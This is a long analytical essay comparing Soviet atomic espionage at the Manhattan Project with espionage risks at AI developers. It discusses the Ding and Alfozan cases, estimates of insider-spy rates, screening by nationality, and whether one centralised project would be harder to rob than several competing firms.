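Foreigners have many ordinary reasons to be near AI developers' secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Several Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability and allege that some of them share secrets with Beijing. The companies also sell to customers around the world and publish research, from which a foreign intelligence service can learn who works on what.

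Commerce in some ways gives spies better access to AI developers than the wartime alliance gave them to the Manhattan Project. Lend-Lease brought Soviet officials into the United States, but they still had to find someone inside the project. AI developers hire foreign nationals, and the most valuable atomic spies were people who worked on the project. The American government could also limit the number of Soviet officials it admitted, whereas no one approves each conversation between an AI researcher and a customer, investor or recruiter.

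However, an employee's nationality is weak evidence of disloyalty. Hall and Greenglass were born in the United States, and The Spectator's *Lessons from Treachery* (1950) noted after Fuchs's trial that Nunn May was neither a refugee nor a foreigner. Excluding foreigners can also help a rival. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. A company that stopped hiring Chinese researchers would lose many people who would never have spied on it, some of them to competitors.

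Trade also gives friendly and non-aligned states access that a rival may struggle to get. They can invest in AI companies, buy their products and host their data centres without attracting the suspicion that a Chinese firm would. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, an American partner. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received 42 months in prison. The case involved user records rather than AI secrets, but it shows that a friendly state will pay an insider at an American technology company for information it wants badly enough.

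American officials mostly talk about other countries. In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors in AI. He spoke weeks after the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly planting a recording device, though prosecutors have not accused him of working for any state. Groves's security system did worst against a country that its officials didn't regard as the main enemy. Spying by friendly states could similarly go unnoticed today.

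### The American response in 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from careful governance to fast adoption.

One paragraph of the memorandum, on protecting developers, gave the War and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships could include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and improving security at data centres. Help with vetting matters because private companies have no equivalent of the government's security clearances. But developers can decline the offer, and the baseline security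 practices ordered elsewhere in the memorandum are for the government's own national security bodies, though a classified annex may go further.

The memorandum also orders American intelligence agencies to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten the country's security, economy or competitiveness. This is direct evidence that one attacker, the United States, makes collecting AI technologies a priority. The order is not limited to the technologies of named adversaries. Other governments have similar reasons to issue such an order, and American developers have more worth collecting than foreign ones.

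The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum of 13 October, which gives the task force six tasks:

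- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- resolve overlaps between investigations;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
- deal with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies;
- absorb an AI task force set up in January and coordinate civil lawsuits;
- write guidance for prosecutors and advise on legislation.

None of the six specifically mentions theft from AI developers. The memorandum's stated concern is the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, although it also refers to safeguarding American leadership "against compromise", and prosecutors could treat theft as part of general enforcement.

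The task force might prevent a repeat of the split between the FBI and the Army, at least inside the Justice Department. The FBI and the department's National Security Division both sit on it. Prosecutors have to notify it about AI cases only when it asks them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The NSA and the Energy Department, which are supposed to help companies protect themselves, are not members.

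An older body, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, had a job closer to preventing theft. The Justice and Commerce Departments created it in February 2023 to stop hostile states from acquiring sensitive technology, including AI. According to their announcement, reproduced in STL.News' *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, it included FBI agents, customs investigators and 14 federal prosecutors' offices, and focused on illegal exports. The government has since reportedly disbanded it. If so, another body would need to take over its work, which the six tasks of the Justice Department's new body don't mention.

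### Priority and access without an alliance

The lack of an alliance slightly raises the estimate of how much priority China gives to spying on AI developers. Moscow's interest in the bomb grew because of what its spies and scientists reported about the weapon, and its alliance with Washington did not restrain it. A declared rival that expects AI to affect the balance of power has at least as much reason to spy, and more if American export controls stop it from buying what it needs. The difference matters less for friendly states, which can get some of what they want through ordinary business.

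The estimate of China's access should be slightly lower than the Soviet level. American investigators are already looking for Chinese spies, and Chinese officials are not welcomed as Soviet officials were under Lend-Lease. The reduction is small because AI developers hire, publish and sell internationally. Friendly states may have access closer to what the Soviets had in 1943, so a developer that screens only for links to China would not address that risk.

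## Would AI developers have volunteers like those at Los Alamos?

Like Hall, the Los Alamos spy Fuchs had volunteered. He told a leader of the exiled German Communists in Britain that he had information Moscow might want. A state could get an AI developer's secrets much more easily if the company had an employee willing to do the same. Whether it has such an employee depends on what might lead a person to volunteer today.

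### What Fuchs and Hall believed

Fuchs had joined the Communist Party in Germany because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to resist Hitler. In his January 1950 confession to an MI5 investigator, he said he had come to put party discipline above his own ideas of decency. He also said he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying. In the passage that Wellerstein reprints, Fuchs calls the result "a controlled schizophrenia".

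The confession should be read with caution, because Fuchs thought that confessing would let him keep his job at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. He told MI5 that his conscience had turned him against the KGB. After his release from prison, he told KGB officers in Moscow that bourgeois ideology had led him astray and that he had since corrected himself. He clearly adapted the story of his doubts to his listeners, but neither version gives any reason to doubt that communism got him into spying. He accepted money from the KGB at one point, but told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty, having heard that the service used payment to bind its agents.

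According to Vassiliev's notes, Hall gave his reasons in 1944. He said the Soviet Union was the only country that "could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He thought nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, so he wanted the Soviets to follow the work closely so that they would not face blackmail at a peace conference.

In old age, Hall explained his spying as a way to balance American power, and the KGB's file shows that he was already worried about an American monopoly on the bomb in 1944. Wellerstein distrusts Hall's later account and suspects that a brash 19-year-old's ego played a large part, which it may well have. Hall believed that no country should hold the bomb alone and that the Soviet Union deserved to share it, but only the second belief required him to be a communist.

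### Why heavy penalties favour believers

A person who spies for money weighs the payment against the punishment. Atomic spies risked decades in prison or, like the Rosenbergs, execution. If someone thinks he has a one in ten chance of getting caught and would give up $5 million to avoid the sentence, no payment below $500,000 should tempt him. The KGB offered its atomic sources far less than that. Someone who believes he is preventing a war gives less weight to his own years in prison. Heavy penalties therefore deter more of the people who want money, and believers make up a larger share of those who still spy.

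This explanation has limits. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, risked life in prison to sell secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, covers cases since 1947. It found that the most common motive was money before 1990 and divided loyalties, such as attachment to another country, afterwards. About 80% of the spies since 1990 received no payment, and about two thirds had volunteered.

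Herbig could study only people who got caught, and most of them had taken government secrets, so her figures are a rough guide to how software engineers would behave. But they are evidence that people continued to volunteer as spies after Soviet communism collapsed.

### What might move an insider today?

Money is the motive with the best evidence from a technology company. The evidence is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee who spied for Saudi Arabia. Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics* gives the prosecutors' account. A Saudi official met Abouammo in 2014 during a visit to the company's headquarters and later gave him a watch worth at least $20,000. Abouammo then looked up the contact details of two critics of the kingdom. The official paid $100,000 into a relative's bank account in Lebanon and kept paying Abouammo after he left the company.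 However, Abouammo was recruited and did not volunteer as Hall did.

The penalties for stealing from a company are also lower than those for atomic spying, which makes money a more plausible motive than it was at Los Alamos. But many AI researchers are already rich or expect to be. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to seek a valuation above $1 trillion when they go public. An employee with shares has a lot to lose, so a bribe would probably have to be large, though we can only guess how large.

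OpenAI warns its staff that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them, according to the same report, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. In one training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground. These warnings are evidence of what the companies fear, but they don't show how often anybody has tried these tactics.

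Engineers at private companies have taken secrets out of loyalty to their home country before. A. Q. Khan, a nationalist, took enrichment secrets from the European nuclear industry to Pakistan in the 1970s. Herbig's findings on divided loyalties suggest that this motive has become more common among American spies. There is much less public evidence of it at AI developers, mainly the statements and foreign contacts in the two cases below, both of which have other explanations.

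A foreign government could also put pressure on an employee's relatives. This would work even on people who have no sympathy for that government, so it is especially worrying for companies with many staff from authoritarian countries. Prosecutors have not alleged it in either of the cases below, but that is only weakly reassuring, because a person whose family is under threat has a strong reason to keep quiet. In the atomic cases, relatives helped the spies rather than being used to pressure them. Greenglass's wife carried the KGB's request to him, and Fuchs's sister in America helped him make contact with his courier.

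Belief in open software is a motive that the atomic spies could not have had in its present form. Some engineers object on principle to secrecy in software, and one of them might conceivably leak a model. But anyone with this conviction can legally work for a company that publishes its models. A leaker with this motive would also probably want to release the model to everybody rather than pass it to one government, as a spy does. Foreign intelligence services would still benefit from a public leak. The idea that this belief would lead anyone to spy on AI developers remains conjecture.

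Hall's fear of a monopoly could return more easily. AI companies say their technology could dominate future warfare and change the balance of power between states. An employee who believes this, and who distrusts his company or the American government, already shares part of Hall's reasoning. To act as Hall did, he would also need a country he trusted with the technology. Communism led many educated people in the 1940s to trust the Soviet Union, but no rival of the United States has a comparable following among American researchers now. Someone with Hall's worry might go to a journalist, a regulator or another company instead. This too is conjecture, and even if it's true of most people, Moscow needed only one volunteer like Hall to get the information.

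### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an AI developer's employee looks more like an attempt to start a business than a spy operation. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. The charges did not cover model weights.

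While working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, while theft of trade secrets can be for the benefit of anyone other than the owner. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge and left the seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

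Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes an order in which Chhabria found insufficient evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The dates mattered because Ding applied for a government talent plan in Shanghai in late 2023, months after that period. His application said he would help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. This is the closest the public evidence comes to showing a patriotic motive, but he was writing to people who might give him money, and he might have written the same without any patriotic feeling.

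The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. When he acquitted Ding of espionage, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding was persistent, copying files for about a year, but neither description suggests that an intelligence service was directing him.

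Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The risk of a year in prison will deter far fewer people than the risks Fuchs and the Rosenbergs ran.

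Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. The government can impose sanctions without proving a crime in court, so the sanctions don't restore the espionage finding. In January an FBI official called the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. That description is no longer accurate, though some later press reports still said Ding had given the secrets to China.

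### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team until the FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors say he hid the recording device behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, not theft of trade secrets or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). The single count carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

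OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. He allegedly targeted conversations instead. Prosecutors said in November that they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from September, many of which discussed "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company.

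Several allegations concern Saudi Arabia. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Alfozan repeatedly used an OpenAI tool to look for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He was also in touch with the minister. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, describes messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family allegedly urged Alfozan to come home and work on an AI project. If this account is accurate, it is evidence of job recruitment, which governments commonly and legally attempt.

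Alfozan's contacts have an innocent explanation too. The Saudi press had celebrated him as a technology pioneer, and the minister attended a round table that he hosted in San Francisco. His lawyers say that he has no covert ties to the Saudi government. After the arrest, a Saudi military official rebooked flights out of America for Alfozan's wife and son. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, the lawyers say the official is the wife's brother-in-law.

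In October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both, as quoted in AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). A month later they told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier refused bail, ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

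So far, the case is evidence only that a product engineer may have been able to record executives for weeks, not that Saudi Arabia spied on OpenAI. A conviction on the present charge wouldn't establish whether Saudi Arabia was involved, because the charge doesn't depend on whom the recordings were for.

### How many spies should a company expect?

Two prosecutions provide little evidence about insiders who haven't been caught, so an analyst might borrow a rate from the Manhattan Project. In 2015 Wellerstein counted three identified wartime spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. In 2019 Klehr and Haynes identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer. Assuming a round figure of 2,500 staff at the end of the war, the four identified spies were about 0.16% of the laboratory's staff.

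Historians have named about a dozen sources across the whole project, depending on whether one includes people such as Nunn May, who worked in Canada. That is about 0.01% of a workforce of nearly 129,000. The rate would be even lower among everyone who ever worked on the project, because turnover was high.

If an AI developer has 5,000 staff, and each independently has the same probability *p* of being a spy, the expected number of spies is 5,000 × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5,000.

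| Assumed rate | Expected spies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, about the rate for the whole project | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1%, somewhat below the rate for Los Alamos | 5 | Over 99% |

Both rates count the same spies from the same project but divide by different numbers of people, so one suggests that the company probably has no spy and the other that it almost certainly has several. Most of the 129,000 people built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for, so they had little to offer Moscow. Including them lowers the rate without making the bomb's design any safer. A much larger share of the staff at Los Alamos knew something worth stealing.

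An AI developer's 5,000 staff also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Suppose only 500 of them can get at the most important secrets. Applying the 0.1% rate to those 500 gives 0.5 expected spies and a 39% chance of at least one, the same result as applying the whole-project rate to all 5,000. But this is the chance of a spy with access to the most important secrets, who would be much worse for the company than a spy in the sales office. A company should count the people who can reach a particular secret before it applies any rate.

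The formula also assumes that people decide independently, and spies often don't. Greenglass's family drew him in, and prosecutors said that Abouammo helped connect a colleague at Twitter with the Saudis' go-between. For the same average number of spies, clustering makes it less likely that there are any and more likely that there are several at once.

The historical counts are minimums as well, since it took more than seventy years to identify Seborer. How far to raise them is unclear. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one spy "means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for the number, and his firm has a commercial interest in companies worrying about spies. The larger uncertainty is whether rates of spying from a time when many scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union apply to AI researchers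 at all.

### The case against screening by nationality

Refusing to employ people from certain countries would be a poor way for a company worried about foreign loyalties to screen staff. Herbig's data give the idea some support, since American spies after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. But spies are so rare that a difference in rates is not enough to make a good filter.

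Suppose that 1,000 of the company's 5,000 staff are foreign nationals, that it has five spies on average, and that a foreigner is five times as likely as a citizen to be one. These numbers are invented, and the last is meant to favour screening. On average, about 2.8 of the spies would then be foreigners and 2.2 would be citizens. If the company dismissed every foreigner, it would lose about 997 loyal people and still have an 89% chance of employing at least one spy.

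A list of suspect countries also has to include the right ones. A ban on Chinese staff would not have affected Alfozan, who, according to the Financial Times, was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. Abouammo had American and Lebanese citizenship and spied for Saudi Arabia. Fuchs, a German refugee, spied for the Soviet Union, which was fighting Germany.

The deportation of Qian Xuesen, who went on to build China's missiles, shows how much damage a mistaken suspicion can do. Qian had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked for the American military during the war. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties, and it kept him from leaving the country until it deported him in 1955.

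A spy could have given China American designs, but would have found it much harder to pass on Qian's judgement about which designs were worth trying. AI research also depends on this kind of judgement, and researchers take it with them when they leave. A developer that dismisses foreign researchers could give a rival more useful knowledge than it protects, especially if they can't continue their work anywhere but at the rival.

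Screening people when they are hired also misses that they may change later. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010 and had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. Aviv Nahum told the Wall Street Journal that the usual approach is to check who someone is and then trust what that person does. His company sells software for detecting insider threats, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but Ding's case supports him.

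A company can check everyone's conduct without guessing at anyone's loyalties. Ding uploaded confidential files for about a year, and while he was in China he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be in the office. Both left traces that Google could have looked for whatever his nationality. OpenAI found the hidden recorder during a routine check, about two days after someone put it there, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. By then, if prosecutors are right, Alfozan had been recording meetings for most of September.

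## Does it matter that AI is built by competing firms instead of one state programme?

The American government ran and funded the atomic bomb project as one secret programme. Frontier AI models come from several private companies that compete for customers, investors and staff. This competition makes the value of their work public, gives a foreign intelligence service more places to look for similar secrets, and leaves each company to decide how much it can afford to spend on security.

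### Public signals of value

Groves tried to hide the bomb project's existence. Flerov inferred it from the absence of papers in journals, and Beria reportedly suspected that his own spies' reports were a trick. An AI developer has to persuade customers and investors that its models are valuable, so it publishes test scores, sells access and talks to the press. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud who now invests in security companies, thinks that having so much value concentrated in a handful of companies makes them bigger targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

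The companies even publicise models that the public can't use, whereas a spy in 1944 would have worked hard to learn comparable facts about the plutonium bomb. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but limited its release because of its hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). In August it disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described this model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a later version of Mythos (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

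The American government adds to the publicity. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA also said that an adversary who stole the discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese newspaper's summary of a Financial Times report. Any intelligence service can therefore learn from the news that some AI companies hold discoveries worth stealing.

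Public claims can mislead because companies profit from exaggerating. Some researchers told Fortune that smaller, cheaper and openly available models could already do much of what Mythos did. A suspicious intelligence chief might therefore discount the announcements, as Beria supposedly discounted the British reports. But he could also have his staff test the products, which Moscow could not do with the bomb. According to the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the generally available Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and more safeguards.

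The KGB took almost two years after the first solid British reports to make the bomb its main technical priority. Public evidence should shorten that kind of delay for AI, though a government can't learn from it how much the technology will eventually matter.

Commercial sales also let a state buy some of what it would otherwise steal. Anthropic warned in its August report that as companies check customers more strictly and defend against distillation (training one model on another's outputs), stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

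### How much do extra targets matter?

Suppose that five companies hold equivalent secrets and that each has a 10% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, compared with 10% if a single company with the same protection held the secrets. These numbers are invented to show which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
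|---|---|
| Five companies, each at an independent 10% | 41% |
| The same, but half of each company's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 28% |
| Four companies at 5% and one at 30% | 43% |
| Only two of the five companies hold the secret, each at 10% | 19% |
| One project facing five attempts, each with a 10% chance | 41% |
| One project facing five attempts, each with a 5% chance | 23% |
| One project facing ten attempts, each with a 5% chance | 40% |

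The companies' risks are probably not independent, because AI companies can depend on the same cloud providers and commercial software. In the second row, the assumed chance that a shared flaw exposes all five companies is 5%, and each company's separate risk is lowered so that its overall risk stays at 10%. The chance of at least one theft falls, but the chance that all five lose their secrets rises from one in 100,000 to about 5%. Shared flaws are therefore less harmful than separate ones if one stolen copy does nearly all the damage, but more harmful if a country is relying on at least one company to keep its secrets.

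If the average risk stays the same, one careless company raises the total chance of a theft only slightly, but it matters a great deal for deciding where to spend money on security. Even if the four better-protected companies in the third row became impossible to rob, the careless one would still leave a 30% chance of a theft.

The secrets also have to be equivalent. If only the leading company has what the thief wants, the other four don't affect the chance of that theft, which is 10%. The companies' secrets probably overlap only partly, so the right number of targets to count for any given secret is somewhere between one and five.

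The 41% figure also assumes that the attacker makes one attempt on each company. A service with enough staff for five operations could aim all five at a single project, and if each had an independent 10% chance of success, the total risk would still be 41%. Merging the companies therefore reduces the risk only if it leads to fewer attempts or makes each one less likely to succeed. For example, a failed attempt might put the guards on alert, or the merged project might have better security. But as the last two rows show, if better security halves each attempt's chance of success, an attacker can bring the risk back to about where it was by doubling the number of attempts.

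Extra targets matter less when the attacker is very likely to succeed against any one of them. RAND (2024) estimated that the most capable states had a more than 80% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model. That estimate covers one route of attack, not the overall chance of stealing the weights. But if the overall chance were also 80% per company, theft from a single company would already be likely, and four more targets would add little to the chance of at least one theft.

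The Manhattan Project wasn't really a single target either. Soviet intelligence got most of its early information about the American work through London, because the British and American governments shared reports. A state AI project with foreign partners, contractors and several sites would also give spies more than one way in.

### Would one project be harder to rob?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the arguments on each side. Hadshar and Davidson, who describe the note as rough, expect merging the Western projects to make theft harder because there would be fewer security systems to defend and perhaps fewer models, and the merged project would have more money and access to the government's best protection.

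A large enough project could lose some of this advantage, because the number of people and buildings to protect grows with its size. Hadshar and Davidson also think that a single project might provoke more serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. They could not say whether better security or attackers' stronger motivation would matter more. Their best guess is that centralising would protect the weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

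Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, which would remove part of the case for merging them. A critic in the online discussion of the note argued that this would not work, because the group would be only as secure as its weakest company and more projects mean more people who could leak. The first point holds if the weakest company's secrets are as valuable as the leader's, but a thief would gain less from a company that is a year behind. The second depends on how many people a merged project would employ, and it might well keep most of the companies' staff.

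Another critic objected to comparing one merged project with several separate ones on the same date, because the merged project would probably be more advanced. The critic proposed comparing them at the same level of capability. The reward for stealing a model would then be equal in both cases, and the merged project would have better security, so merging would make theft less likely. Merging might also bring dangerous models sooner, but the critic wanted to treat that as a separate question.

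The reply was that a state project would change how Beijing saw the reward, even if the models were identical. If Washington put all its resources into one project, China's leaders would have more reason to believe that AGI was what mattered most and that the United States meant to dominate, so they would try harder to steal the weights than if private companies had built the same models. The critic found this plausible but preferred "motivation" to "incentive", and the note now uses that word. The critic added that a project set up for safety might send a different signal, and the reply was that a project to beat China was much more likely.

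The Soviet record only weakly supports the idea that a state project is a powerful signal to rivals. Moscow learned early that Britain had decided to build a bomb, yet Stalin waited until Hiroshima to match the foreign effort. However, the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and had few resources to spare. China could respond much faster to an American AI project, particularly if Washington announced it.

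On balance, one project would probably be harder to steal from than five companies with their present security. Its advantage would be smaller if all five companies had to meet a strict government standard, and a determined Chinese response could eliminate it.

### Compartments, clearances and isolation

Besides compartmentalising information and requiring security clearances, Groves isolated workers through remote sites, guarded fences and monitored mail, which made it harder to pass information out. A government AI project might isolate its staff in all three ways.

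Information was less compartmentalized at Los Alamos than at the project's factories. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that the designers had to discuss one another's problems, and the scientific staff met at a regular colloquium. These discussions helped them finish the bomb, but also let Fuchs learn about work outside his own. Groves had in effect accepted weaker security in return for faster work at the laboratory where a spy could learn the most.

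The clearance system let in Fuchs, whom the Americans had relied on Britain to vet. It also let in Hall, and a background check could hardly have predicted that he would offer to spy for Moscow after he arrived.

Isolation did hinder the KGB, which lost touch with Fuchs for several months when he moved to New Mexico. But staff could visit nearby towns and go on leave, and guards could not stop them from carrying out what they remembered. In June 1945 Fuchs met Gold in Santa Fe and gave him a description of the bomb.

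Some companies are adopting milder versions of these measures. The web page for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, lists plans from October 2024 for several clearance levels and for compartments that separate different kinds of secret (Anthropic, 2026). The plans also included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps for listening devices.

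These controls would probably have stopped Greenglass, a machinist, from browsing the design documents. They would have done less against Fuchs, who needed the most valuable information for his job. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its main security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a state, as Fuchs was.

Clearances for employees also leave out many people who work with the models. For almost a year, until April 2026, about 50,000 people employed through outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, and only the vendors had vetted them, according to ai.rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned that April, from an outside tip, that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to, including an early version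 of Mythos. They could use that version for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights. The contractors could query the model without getting the file that contains it, which is how a compartment should work.

Stricter security would slow a company down. In a competitive industry, even a delay much shorter than the eighteen months that Szilard blamed on compartmentalization can be decisive. A company that is three months ahead of a rival, and would otherwise progress at the same speed, would lose its lead after 30 months if security slowed it by 10%, and after a year if security slowed it by 25%. The Manhattan Project also lost time to secrecy, but no American competitor could overtake it.

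Strict security would also hurt hiring. Manhattan Project scientists accepted censored mail and life behind a fence because their country was at war, and they had no other bomb project with looser rules to join. An AI researcher who dislikes such rules can move to a competitor. Government-style vetting would also delay or exclude many of the foreign researchers these companies depend on.

### Staff who move between rivals

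Employees often move between AI companies, and some have been accused of taking confidential files with them. According to Mint, OpenAI and Apple have fought in court over such claims about poached employees, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim in a suit against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These allegations come from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. They are evidence that companies worry about losing files to each other, but they are not direct evidence about foreign espionage.

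Engineers keep what they have learned when they change employers, even if a lawsuit recovers the files they took. As people move, the companies' knowledge becomes more alike, so a thief can get the same idea from more than one of them. This brings the industry closer to the assumption of five equivalent targets. Even if a company spends heavily to protect a training method, a less careful competitor may acquire it by hiring someone who knows it.

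The companies also treat each other as potential spies. OpenAI's training sessions warn staff about competitors as well as foreign states. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Rivals can also learn from a product without infiltrating the company that makes it. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers of distilling its models, according to CyberScoop.

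A cloud provider has better physical access to the AI models it hosts than most of the developer's rivals do. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon or Google could extract the weights of Anthropic's Claude models from data centres "without too much difficulty", though at great risk to their business and reputation. Someone replied on Anthropic's behalf that its policy excludes this threat. The critic answered that the policy excludes insiders, and that this word naturally means Anthropic's own employees and contractors, not a data-centre provider's staff.

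Amazon and Google are unlikely to try this, since they could lose a major customer and the trust of many others. A foreign intelligence service has less to lose. If it recruited someone with the right access at a cloud provider, it could exploit the same opening without the provider's knowledge. So a company with no reason to fear its business partners still has to worry about their employees.

### Who pays for security, and who bears the loss?

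A company pays the full cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm if a state steals a dangerous model. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and the rest of the country $90 billion. The measure would save the company an average of $0.5 billion, which is less than it costs, but would save the country as a whole $5 billion.

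Each company's security spending also protects less when several companies hold similar secrets. In the example of five equivalent targets, a company that made itself impossible to rob would reduce the chance of at least one theft only from 41% to 34%. It would bear all the cost and delay of that security, while a thief could still get the same secrets from any of the other four.

Anthropic's policy reflects this competitive pressure. It now separates what the company will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says in it that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, those recommendations included RAND's SL4 when the company rewrote the policy in February. A company has an obvious interest in describing expensive security as other companies' responsibility too, but that doesn't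 mean the competitive pressure isn't real.

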